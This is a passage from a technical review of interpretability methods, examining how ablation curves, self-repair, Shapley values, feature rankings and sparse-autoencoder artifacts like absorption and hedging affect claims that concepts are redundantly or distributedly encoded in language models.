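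Measuring accuracy can also make units look redundant when they are removed together. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed single units and pairs of units from a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For one pair, the network misclassified more than half of the images of the digit 6 only when both units were missing. They interpret this as redundancy, but units whose contributions simply add could produce the same result. Suppose the logit for "6" is 3 above the next highest, and each unit contributes 2 to that lead. Removing one unit leaves a lead of 1, so the answer is still right, but removing both brings it to −1, so the answer is wrong. The apparent interaction comes from the threshold at zero, where the answer changes. The joint removals of Amjad and colleagues have the same ambiguity, so a test for redundancy should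 use a logit difference.

The digit classifier also provides an example of pooling. Most of the loss from removing one unit was on images of the digit 1, although the 11.6-point drop in overall accuracy suggests a moderately useful unit. Removing another unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points.

### The name features in GPT-2

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) infers redundancy in GPT-2 small from a nearly flat ablation curve. It uses a version of the recipient-naming task that Li and Janson used, with names drawn from a pool of 16. The measure m is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the giver's name.

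Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 features on activations after layer 9, at the last token of the prompt. Every name had at least one feature that activated strongly when that name was the answer and much more weakly when the name was the giver's. Munigety then removed the most selective features together.

| Features removed | Mean m | Loss | Loss expected if effects add | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
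| 0 | 3.71 | | | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 98.4% |
| 3 | 3.54 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 0.38 | | 98.4% |

Removing 15 features reduces the preference by only about a tenth and hardly lowers accuracy. Munigety concludes that the network has redundant pathways for the task and that the SAE captures part of a distributed code.

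The column of expected losses is not in the paper but follows from two of its results. Each of the top ten features serves a different name, and removing one lowers m by 0.67 on average when its own name is the answer but has almost no effect on other prompts. If all 16 names are equally common, each feature matters on one prompt in 16, so removing all ten should lower the mean by 10 × 0.67 / 16 = 0.42. The observed loss was 0.39. The match is looser at small k, perhaps because the observed loss then depends on how often one or two names happened to be the answer.

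The pooled curve is therefore roughly what ten features would produce if they worked on different prompts and did not interact. Even if each feature carried the entire effect for its name, removing all ten could lower the mean by at most 10/16, or 63%. The curve is flat up to k = 10 largely because it averages over names, so the flatness alone does not show redundancy.

This calculation is less certain because a later section of the paper gives the average loss per feature as 0.89 rather than 0.67, which would predict a pooled loss of 0.56. The observed loss would then be smaller than the sum, whereas redundancy among the ten features would make it larger. It is also unclear why features 11 to 15 add no loss. They may serve names that the top ten already cover, or have little effect on the output, but Munigety measured single-feature effects only for the top ten.

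Removing the feature for "Mary" lowers m by 0.97 when Mary is the answer, about a quarter of the average preference. Removing the feature for "Eve" lowers it by 0.30, or 8%. The average drop across names is 18%. These drops are too small to change most answers, so accuracy stays at 98%. They also show that no name depends entirely on its most selective feature.

Other features at the same layer may carry the remaining four fifths in small additive shares, or may hold a full second copy. The remainder could also come from an attention head in the next layer, which copies names to the end of the prompt, downstream of where Munigety removed the features. A test for redundancy would use only the prompts where Mary is the answer, rank the features by their effect on those prompts, and check whether removing several together causes a larger loss than the sum of the losses from removing each alone.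 The result would still come from one small model (124 million parameters), one sentence template and a small SAE, all of which Munigety lists as limitations.

### Joint removals

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports such a test on attention heads, with the same model and task. It compares the primary heads, which normally copy the right name to the end of the prompt, with backup heads that can take over when the primary heads are missing. In the intact model, the preference m was 2.57. The losses from removing each of the 11 heads separately add up to 0.67, but removing them together lowered m by 1.30, about half its intact value. This joint loss was 4.6 times the loss from removing only the primary heads. For a random set of 11 heads, the joint loss was close to the sum of the individual losses.

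This is good evidence of redundancy, because the measure has no threshold and the random set shows that removing 11 heads does not by itself produce an excess. Munigety may be right that GPT-2 small solves the task redundantly, but the name-feature curve doesn't show it. The heads span several layers, so the result doesn't show whether the features within one layer back each other up.

A negligible loss from a single removal is much weaker evidence. In a language model with modified feed-forward layers, *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that ablating one unit changed predictions by less than 0.001 nats, and attributes this to redundancy. But a concept split additively into a thousand equal shares would give the same result. The paper also reports that removing blocks of units did more damage than the single removals added together, which an additive code cannot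 explain. It recommends ablating a concept's direction instead of individual units, because this removes the concept from every unit at once. This measures the total effect well but doesn't show how many units share it.

Papers use "redundancy" for different results. When features are full copies of each other, the loss from removing them together exceeds the sum of the losses from removing each alone. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) uses the word for the opposite pattern, in a model trained on gene activity in single cells. For 20 pairs of SAE features from shared biological pathways, the median ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the single effects was 0.74. A ratio below 1 can arise when features work in sequence, because removing either one already causes most of the loss. If both features were essential, the ratio would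 be 0.5. By the definition used here, this result does not indicate that one feature can replace the other.

### Self-repair

Additivity also fails if later parts of the network respond to the missing features. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. On 1,209 factual prompts, the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. They compared the layer's direct effect on the answer's logit, measured with the rest of the network held fixed, to its total effect, which includes the response of later layers.

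For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers that depend on the missing output. Some later attention layers contributed more than usual, and some feed-forward layers that normally lower the logit of the answer lowered it less. This compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training, so exposure to missing units during training cannot explain the result.

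*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes an interventionist account of causation, in which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y while every other variable stays fixed. An ablation curve records total rather than direct effects, so a feature can be a direct cause of the answer even if ablating it barely changes the curve.

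Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same response when they removed single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on it. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, removing the head improved the prediction. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

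#### Rescaling

Some of the apparent repair comes from LayerNorm, the step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, and the rescaling then enlarges everything that remains. If S and S′ are the scale before and after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

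Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change of scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling can offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as rough.

A logit difference largely avoids this problem, because the same formula applies with m in place of the logit. If m = 3 and the head contributed 0.5 to it, m changes by 0.02 × 3 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.45, which is close in size to the head's contribution.

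#### Opposition before any ablation

More recent work suggests that much self-repair is not really a reaction to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons with a large influence on the answer. Instead of only deleting their signal, they adjusted it in steps, from its value on the original statement (λ = 1), through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0), to its value on a matched statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1). At each step they measured how much other neurons and directions contributed to the answer, and fitted a straight line:

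E(λ) = own + γλ

Of the 81 later neurons and directions, 68 had a reliable slope, whereas a backup that switches on only when the main signal fails would give a flat line followed by a jump. The fitted lines also predicted intermediate steps that the fit had not used (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). For 52 of them the slope was negative. These oppose the right answer less as the main signal weakens, so removing the signal also removes some existing opposition. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The use of a logit difference may be part of the reason.

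Ahmad and colleagues argue that this standing opposition is the single explanation that earlier work failed to find. Their evidence is strong for true-or-false answers, but it consists of averages on one narrow task, and they chose the 81 candidates because they were linked to words about truth. The evidence is compatible with the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw on individual tokens of ordinary text.

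In the same experiment, giving the one or two main neurons their values from the opposite statement reduced the total effect by 53 to 57%. This figure has to be halved for comparison with R(k), because doing the same to every neuron would reverse the answer and count as a 200% loss. If the response is linear, removing the neurons' signal would therefore reduce the effect by a little over a quarter, which is still a very large share for at most two neurons.

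Intact models show similar opposition between whole layers. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to write a vector that partly reverses what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' vectors was about −0.2, where 0 would mean unrelated directions and −1 exact opposites. The pattern was absent in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the backup heads there. In models that do show it, removing a feature may have little effect even when nothing else carries the same information, because the next layer would have cancelled most of the feature's contribution anyway.

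#### Consequences for the curve

Only some forms of self-repair distort an ablation curve. Suppose ten features in one layer each add 1 to m, and a later counterweight cancels 70% of whatever they add. With all ten features intact, m is 3, and each removal lowers it by 0.3, or 10% of the effect. Plotted as a share of the total effect, the curve is the same as it would be without the counterweight, because the compensation shrinks every step and the total by the same factor.

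Compensation from another source changes the curve's shape. A backup head that copies the name from earlier in the prompt can restore the answer after the researcher removes all ten features. The curve then flattens below 100%, as it would if the ranking had missed some important features. Additivity also fails if the ranking includes both a feature and its counterweight. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the output and a counterweight downstream subtracts 0.7. Removing the feature lowers the output by 0.3, and removing the counterweight raises it by 0.7. These changes add up to a gain of 0.4, but removing both lowers the output by 0.3.

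### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, divide a joint effect among features that interact. Instead of removing the features in one fixed order, one considers every possible order and averages the extra loss that each feature causes at the moment of its removal:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [L(features before i, and i) − L(features before i)]

The values add up to the loss from removing all the features together, so they can be used as shares when calculating the effective number of features, as long as none is negative. If one feature carries everything, its value is 1 and the others get 0. If two features are full copies, the entire loss occurs when the second one is removed. Each is removed second in half of the orders, so each has a value of 1/2.

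Two features that are both essential also get 1/2 each, because whichever goes first takes the whole effect with it. Shapley values therefore correct the mistake of giving copies no credit, but cannot distinguish redundancy from mutual dependence. For that, one needs an interaction score:

I(A, B) = L(A and B) − L(A) − L(B)

The interaction between two features is the drop in performance from ablating both, minus the sum of the drops from ablating each alone. If losing the concept entirely counts as a drop of 1, the interaction is +1 when each feature carries a full copy of the concept, 0 when their effects are additive, and −1 when both features are essential. The Shapley interaction index averages this interaction over different sets of other features that are already missing.

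Some papers define the score by the effect of features when they are present, which reverses its sign. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) gives examples from Llama-3.2-1B. A feature for words that begin with J and a feature for "Jacob" have a synergy of −0.375, so they provide overlapping evidence. The J feature and a later feature for given names have a synergy of +0.156, because the model handles names like "Jacob" better with both than with either alone.

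*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) tests whether interaction scores identify feature pairs that matter. Among the top 10% of features, masking pairs with high interaction scores reduced performance more than masking random pairs on all three datasets. The paper attributes the difference to interaction because both groups came from the same pool. But features in that pool still vary in strength, so masking high-scoring pairs may reduce performance more partly because they contain stronger features. A better control would use random pairs whose single-feature effects match those of the high-scoring pairs.

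Computing exact Shapley values is impractical for a long ranking because fifty features have about 10¹⁵ subsets, so researchers have to sample. With 200 random orders, this takes 10,000 runs per input, while a single curve that removes one more feature at each step takes 50. The values also have to be calculated separately for different kinds of input. If ten kinds of input each rely on a different feature, the averaged values are ten equal shares and give an effective number of 10, even though the effective number is 1 on every input.

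## How the ranking of features shapes the curve

The order in which a researcher removes features can change the shape of an ablation curve. Suppose five features carry 50%, 30%, 10%, 5% and 5% of a concept's effect, and their effects are additive. Removing the largest first gives cumulative losses of 50%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 100%. Removing the smallest first gives 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%, which makes the same concept look much more distributed.

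No ranking can do better than the best possible choice of features. If R*(k) is the largest loss that removing any set of at most k features can cause, then

R(k) ≤ R*(k)

because the top k features are one such set. A steep curve is therefore stronger evidence than a flat one. If the loss appears on new inputs and matched random sets do little damage, a steep curve establishes that removing some small set is sufficient to eliminate most of the effect, whatever the ranking method. For example, Hoang and colleagues ablated nine TopK features in one of their in-context tasks and lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while matched random sets left it at 93.6% on average. A flat curve shows only that this particular ranking did not find such a set.

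Searching directly for the best set of features is not feasible, so researchers use approximations. An SAE with 16,384 features has about 4 × 10³⁵ sets of ten, and the problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves large cases efficiently.

### Ranking methods

| Method | Score of feature i | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Mean of fᵢ with the concept minus mean without it | Much more active when the concept is present |
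| Correlation | Correlation of fᵢ with the label | Activity follows the label closely, even if it is weak |
| Probe weight | Size of the feature's weight in a trained classifier | The classifier relies on it, given the other features |
| Decoder alignment | Size of v · dᵢ, where v is a concept direction | Its direction is close to the concept's |
| Gradient attribution | fᵢ × (dᵢ · ∇m) | Removing it would lower m if the model were linear |
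| Integrated gradients | The same, with ∇m averaged between zero and the actual strengths | The same, with some allowance for nonlinearity |
| Single-feature ablation | Fall in m when only feature i is missing | Removing it alone lowers m |
| Greedy selection | Extra fall in m after the earlier removals | It adds to the loss from the features already removed |
| Learned sparse mask | A trained weight between 0 and 1, with a penalty on the sum of weights | It belongs to a small set that together reproduces some target |

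#### Scores based on activity

Difference in means and correlation can rank the same two features in opposite orders. Suppose half the biographies in a dataset are about women. Feature A has strength 8 in half the women's biographies and 0 everywhere else, while feature B has strength 0.5 in all the women's biographies and 0 in the men's. The difference in means is 4 for A and 0.5 for B, but the correlation with the label is 0.58 for A and 1 for B. If each unit of strength adds the same amount to m, removing A lowers the average m in women's biographies eight times as much as removing B. In Munigety's GPT-2 experiment, the more selective name features tended to have smaller effects (a correlation of −0.56).

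Both scores also depend on which examples without the concept are used for comparison. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of neurons in the Pythia models, gives the example of looking for a "politician" feature by comparing politicians' names with random words. Few random words are about people, so a feature for "person" would score almost as well as one for "politician". Ablating the top features might then remove much more than the intended concept.

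#### Probe weights and directions

*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) introduced a method that ranks neurons by their weights in a linear classifier. These weights can be unstable, because a classifier can often reach the same accuracy with different features. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on their truth task with different penalties on large weights. Training accuracy stayed at 98% or higher, but the top 30 features changed. The probe with a weak penalty shared 23 of them with the unpenalized probe, the one with a stronger penalty shared 18, and the one with the strongest penalty shared only 4. Ablation curves based on different probes could therefore look quite different.

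Another problem with decoder alignment is that it ignores whether a feature activates. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a feature's decoder direction can match a concept's true direction even if the encoder never activates the feature when the concept is present. Ablating that feature would then subtract nothing.

#### Gradients and single ablations

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) notes that for a linear classifier, gradient attribution, integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same scores when activations are measured from their mean. The methods differ when the model is nonlinear. If either of two features is enough to produce the full output, gradient attribution and single-feature ablation both give them a score of zero, but integrated gradients can give them positive scores. For example, if m = min(1, f₁ + f₂) and both strengths are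 1, integrated gradients scales both up together from zero and gives each feature a score of 1/2, because the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second.

Ablating each feature alone is the most direct way to score it, but a score near zero is ambiguous. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports that ablating individual neurons linked to people's gender or occupation had very little effect on the model's answers. Those neurons may only respond to a fact the model computes elsewhere, or other neurons may have compensated for their loss.

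Single effects can also fail to add up because of the output measure. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) measured gender bias in GPT-2 small by the ratio of the probabilities of "he" and "she". It set neurons to the values they would have if the prompt mentioned a man or woman instead of a stereotyped profession. The separate effects of the neurons summed to 4.0, but changing all of them together had an effect of 112.3. The paper interprets this as synergy. However, contributions that add in a logit difference multiply in a ratio of probabilities. If the contributions added up in the logit difference, many small separate effects would sum to roughly ln(113), or 4.7. This calculation ignores variation between prompts, but it suggests the ratio scale could account for most of the apparent synergy.

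### Information that the model encodes but does not use

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) identifies two mistakes in research on neuron rankings. One is to judge a ranking by the accuracy of a probe that uses only the top k neurons, because this accuracy also depends on the probe. The other is to assume that the model uses whatever information a probe can find.

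One study examined attributes such as gender, number and tense in multilingual BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. It ranked the 768 neurons in each layer by the weights of a linear probe, by greedy selection with a probe that assumes normally distributed activations, and by difference in mean activation. It then tested both probes with every ranking, including reversed and random ones.

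In almost half of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, every ranking beat a random order, which beat every reversed ranking. In the others, one probe with a random or reversed ranking could outperform the other probe with its own ranking. The Gaussian probe was often more accurate, partly because it memorised the labels of particular words. For small k, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian probe's ranking than with its own. A good probe, as well as a good ranking, can therefore produce a steep accuracy curve.

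The ablations had surprisingly little effect. In most cases, zeroing about 400 neurons in layer 2 did not increase the model's error rate, and in some cases the reversed ranking worked better than the original. The model only had to repeat words visible in its input, which may explain why removing so many neurons did so little harm. After 600 to 700 removals, most errors were nonsensical punctuation.

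Antverg and Belinkov then shifted the activations of the top-ranked neurons towards their average for the opposite attribute, by up to eight times the difference between the averages. When they shifted 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2, 37% of the predicted words had the wrong gender but the right dictionary form, whereas ablating 50 neurons produced no such errors. Ranking neurons by difference in means usually worked best, although it was seldom best in the probe tests.

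This is good evidence that rankings suited to probing are not always suited to intervention. But ranking by difference in means has an advantage here, because each neuron is shifted in proportion to that same difference. The shifts are also a form of steering, so they show that these neurons can change a word's gender but don't establish that the model normally depends on them.

### Features that a probe reads and features that drive the answer

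In September 2026, Tiwari and colleagues compared two rankings of the same 16,384 SAE features. One ranked features by alignment with their truth probe, and the other by the average absolute gradient of the logit difference between "True" and "False" with respect to each feature's strength. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance, and the rank correlation was only 0.10.

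Features near the top of both lists influenced the answers more than the top features of either list alone. Removing 16 shared features flipped about twice as many answers as removing the 16 closest to the probe. Removing the top 16 of the gradient ranking flipped only 5.4%, and removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1%. Removing the shared features took away 5.7% of the activation's length, compared with 13.9% for the probe ranking, so a larger change to the activation does not explain their greater effect.

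The gradient score in this experiment leaves out fᵢ, the feature's strength, so a feature can rank highly even if it is almost never active. The results therefore don't show that gradient attribution is no better than probe alignment. The most effective set of 16 features came from a sparse mask that took feature strengths into account, even though the mask's training target was the probe's reading rather than the model's answer, so much of the difference between the sets may come from how active the features are. Ranking by the full attribution score, fᵢ × (dᵢ · ∇m), would test this.

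Both rankings also use absolute values, which has a visible effect on the ablation curve for the shared features.

| Shared features removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| 16 | 13% |
| 54 | 27% |
| 96 | 31% |
| 126 | 10% |

The last 30 features push the answer in the opposite direction, so removing them undoes most of the effect. The best-subset curve R*(k) cannot fall this way, because a set of at most 126 features can leave out the last 30. A ranking that kept the sign would have placed them at the end or excluded them.

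### What activity alone can identify

In their October 2026 study, Guo and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the gap between activity and effect. Suppose two features always have the same strength on natural text, but m depends only on the second. Any score based on activity ranks them equally, although ablating the first doesn't change m. More generally, two models can produce identical outputs on all natural inputs but respond differently when an intervention moves the activation in a direction in which it never varies on those inputs. No correlation, difference in means or probe weight computed from natural inputs can distinguish these models. A researcher with access to the models' weights can distinguish them by computing their gradients.

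They then tested how much this matters for choosing features, using four models and up to eleven tasks. They selected up to ten features on four fifths of the prompts, zeroed them on the remaining fifth, and measured the absolute change in the average log-probability of the answer. The table gives this change in standard deviations. The figures outside the attribution column are calculated from the differences they report.

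| Model | Attribution | Difference in means | Correlation | Probe coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.17 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.13 | <0.01 |

In Gemma-2-9B, ablating the features with the highest attribution changed the answer's log-probability more than 70 times as much as ablating the same number of features with the largest probe coefficients. A researcher who ranked features only by coefficient would see an almost flat curve and might wrongly conclude that the tasks depend on many features.

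The earlier example with features A and B helps explain the order of the columns. A difference in means favours features whose strength varies a lot. Correlation removes this advantage by dividing by the standard deviation. A regression coefficient divides by the variance, which favours directions along which the activation barely changes. Features chosen by coefficient also caused the smallest changes to the activation when ablated.

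The comparison somewhat favors attribution, because attribution selects the set of features with the largest predicted absolute effect, and the test measures absolute effect. Using held-out prompts does not remove this advantage. A large absolute effect may also be an increase in the answer's probability, which would lower an ablation curve. Guo and colleagues designed this comparison after seeing their aggregate results. A more elaborate test of feature importance was not clearly worse than attribution (the 95% interval for the difference was −0.18 to 1.44). Their activity-based scores used the model's own output as the target, so the results may differ for human labels such as "female".

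### Near-duplicates

Most rankings score each feature once, regardless of which features rank above it. Features with nearly the same activity therefore get similar scores and rank close together. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports that one to five neurons usually stood out as detectors of compound words such as "social security", but each of the top 50 in a layer still performed well on its own.

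Near-duplicates can flatten the curve in two ways. If every feature the model uses has a near-duplicate that it doesn't use, half the places in the ranking are wasted, and k50 roughly doubles. Near-duplicates can also all affect the same inputs. Suppose the top ten "female" features all respond to the word "mother". If removing three of them brings m to its floor on biographies containing that word, removing the other seven has no further effect, and the preference remains intact in biographies that indicate gender by a first name.

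Greedy selection avoids much of this waste by testing every remaining feature again after each removal. Choosing ten features from 1,000 candidates takes nearly 10,000 runs per input, compared with 1,000 for single-feature ablation. If removing another feature never restores any of the effect, and the extra loss it causes never grows as more features are removed, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest loss possible with the same number of removals. Redundant copies violate the second condition. Removing one copy alone causes no loss, so greedy selection gives neither copy priority at the start.

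*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* used greedy selection, although it noted that its measure violates these conditions. In GPT-2 small, changing ten attention heads had as much effect on gender bias as changing all 144. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so they were not necessarily irrelevant.

Training a sparse mask optimizes over all the features together, but which features it selects depends on the training objective. If the model has two full copies of the concept, a mask trained to preserve the effect with as few features as possible will keep only one, and ablating that copy will leave the other one working. To find both copies, the researcher has to train the mask to eliminate the effect.

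### Ranking and measuring on the same inputs

Using the same inputs for the ranking and the curve makes a concept look more concentrated than it is. Suppose 10,000 features have no effect on average, but their measured shares on any set of prompts are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1%. The ten largest shares will average about 3.4%, so if the effects add up, these features will seem to carry a third of the concept's effect, even though they will carry none of it on average on new prompts. The bias is largest at the start of the curve because the features with the largest chance effects rank first.

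Tiwari and colleagues tested whether their result held on new statements by ranking features on half of their statements and ablating them on the other half. Ablating the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, and ablating an equal number of features from the probe's list alone flipped 8.5%. Without the split, the averages over five resamples were 10.5% and 5.9%, with slightly smaller sets of features. The shared features still had the larger effect on new statements, but the ratio between the two effects fell from 1.8 to 1.4. They used only one split, so we can't tell whether this drop is real. They trained the sparse mask on all the statements, so they haven't tested its result on new ones.

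Splitting the prompts at random may not be enough if they share names or sentence templates. To support a claim about gender in general, the new prompts should also use different names and sentence structures.

### Reporting the ranking

A careful researcher plots the curves for several rankings on the same axes, including at least one ranking based on activity and one based on effects, along with curves for matched random sets. At each k, the highest curve gives the best available lower bound on R*(k). Picking the highest curve is itself a form of selection, so the researcher should confirm the chosen ranking on a further set of inputs.

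It also helps to plot the curve with the ranking reversed. With an SAE, the researcher should reverse only the list of candidates, perhaps the top 200, because features at the bottom of the full ranking are mostly inactive. If the original and reversed curves are nearly identical, either the ranking contains no information about the effect or the candidates contribute equally to it. Ablating each candidate alone can distinguish these cases, unless the features compensate for each other's loss.

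A flat curve is more convincing evidence of distributed encoding if the researcher ranks features by single-feature ablation and the losses are additive, meaning that the loss from ablating several features together equals the sum of their individual losses. If this holds for every set of candidates, the k features with the largest individual losses are the best possible set of that size, so R(k) equals R*(k) for those candidates. Researchers can test additivity on only a small fraction of sets, but they can use greedy selection or a mask trained to eliminate the effect to search for combinations that the single ablations missed.

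## How the sparse autoencoder shapes the curve

Even a perfect ranking includes only the features that a particular SAE has learned, so the best-subset curve R*(k) depends on the SAE as well as the language model. R*(k) can change if researchers train a wider SAE on the same activations, or retrain the same SAE from a different random start, even though the language model stays the same. An ablation curve describes the model alone only if the SAE's features are the model's own units.

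### Splitting and absorption

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as one direction, which it adds to the activation of every word that starts with S. An SAE could learn a single feature for this direction, but its training doesn't guarantee that. Chanin and colleagues found two other outcomes for first letters in SAEs on Gemma-2-2B.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can split a concept among several more specific features. One SAE had one feature for words that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for words that begin with an uppercase "L". Splitting does little harm to interpretation, because a researcher can recognise both features from examples and remove them together.

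Absorption is harder to notice. In an SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 3, feature 6510 responds to most words that start with S but not to "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", carries the first letter instead. The "starts with S" component of its direction is about a fifth as large as that of feature 6510, but the feature activates about five times as strongly on this word, so it adds a similar amount. Ablating feature 1085 affected the model's choice of letter far more than ablating any other feature. Ablating everything in feature 1085 except its "starts with S" component had no significant effect.

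SAE training favours using few features. Every "short" starts with S, so the SAE can either activate both a "short" feature and a general "starts with S" feature on the word, or build the S direction into the "short" feature and leave the general one off. Both options can rebuild the activation equally well, but the second uses one feature fewer. In a toy test with four known features, an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one could occur only together with another, the SAE absorbed the more general feature into the more specific one.

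The table shows how this affects a pooled curve in an invented example. The model uses the same direction, with the same strength, for 100 equally common words that start with S, and only the SAE differs.

| What the SAE learned | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature for all 100 words | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One feature for 80 lowercase words, one for 20 capitalised words | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
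| A general feature for 80 words, and 20 features for single words | 80% | 84% | 99% | 100% |
| One feature for each word | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |

With one feature per word, the concept looks as distributed as in the equal-share case described earlier, although the model uses one direction throughout. Plotting each word separately would again distinguish the two cases. Absorption also means that a researcher can't remove the first-letter information from "short" without ablating a feature that also carries the word's meaning.

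Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, with more in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates how common it is, since it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature dominates.

### Hedging and the choice of width

A narrower SAE has less absorption but more hedging, a fault described in *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025). When an SAE has too few features to represent two correlated concepts separately, it can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing some of one concept into the other's feature. Chanin et al. trained an SAE with a single feature on artificial data with two concepts, where the second occurred only with the first. The feature's direction contained about a quarter as much of the second concept as of the first.

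Ablating such a feature subtracts some of the second concept even from inputs where that concept is absent. An ablation curve for the second concept would also be misleading, because small parts of the concept may be spread across the features for everything it correlates with, and the rest may be in the reconstruction error.

One experiment measured hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 new features to a trained SAE and continuing to train it, alongside a copy without the additions. If the old features had contained parts of concepts that the new features took over, the old features' directions should shift along those of the new features. On Gemma-2-2B, this shift was much larger for SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer. It remained above the level expected for random directions even with 65,536 features, the largest number tested.

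Widening the SAE tends to increase absorption and narrowing it tends to increase hedging, so no width is obviously correct for counting a concept's features. A value of k50 means little unless the researcher also reports the SAE's width and the average number of active features per token. The value is more convincing if it stays roughly the same across several widths.

### One direction as many features

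The dependence on the SAE is partly a matter of geometry. Suppose a concept is a direction u of length 1, the activation consists only of some amount of u, and m is the amount of the activation along u. If the features are 100 perpendicular directions dᵢ, also of length 1, then feature i's share of m is

wᵢ = (u · dᵢ)²

If the concept's direction u coincides with one of the feature directions dᵢ, that feature has the whole effect, and the effective number of features is 1. If u makes the same angle with all 100 feature directions, each feature has a 1% share of the effect, and the effective number is 100. The activation is the same in both cases, and subtracting its component along u removes the concept in one step. Whether the concept looks concentrated or distributed depends only on the basis, the set of directions used to describe the activation.

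Real SAEs can divide a single direction in this way. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies the unusually large values that language models produce in a few coordinates, mainly at a few token positions. These massive activations can make one direction account for most of the variance in a layer. In the middle layers of ten models, it accounted for 70 to 99.9%.

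One feature would be enough to represent the concept, but each of the ten sparse autoencoders had 38 to 106 features that each carried part of it, and five had no feature closely aligned with it. In GPT-2, adding a penalty on feature strengths raised the number of partly aligned features from 65 to 1,307, although many of these may be only slightly aligned.

These features also have components outside the dominant direction, which can cancel when the features are active together. Ablating one feature breaks the cancellation. In four models, subtracting only these components of a feature caused 88 to 100% of the average loss from ablating the whole feature. Such a feature can therefore rank near the top under single-feature ablation without carrying anything a person would call a concept.

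This matters for choosing features as well as for interpreting them. Delisle and Tan selected five of the top 50 features to change the model's choice between "is" and "are". With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2 or Pythia-1.4B. After they excluded features aligned with the dominant direction, it worked in 9% of cases in GPT-2 and 32% in Pythia-1.4B. In Gemma-2-2B, the success rate was about 64% with either ranking. Gemma's dominant direction is weaker, so the copying and induction results in Gemma-2-2B are less likely to be affected.

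#### Separate features for separate contexts

An SAE can also learn nearly the same direction twice and use it in different contexts. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, call this feature sharding. In an SAE on Pythia-160M, one feature responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but the features activated 316 and 57 times in total and only 7 times on the same token. Adding either direction to the model's activation had similar effects on its output, which suggests that later layers treat the two similarly.

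Across more than 600 SAEs, near-duplicates were more common among dominant features, meaning those with the largest average share of total feature strength. In the median SAE, features in the top quarter by dominance had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature. Rankings based on activity will tend to favour dominant features.

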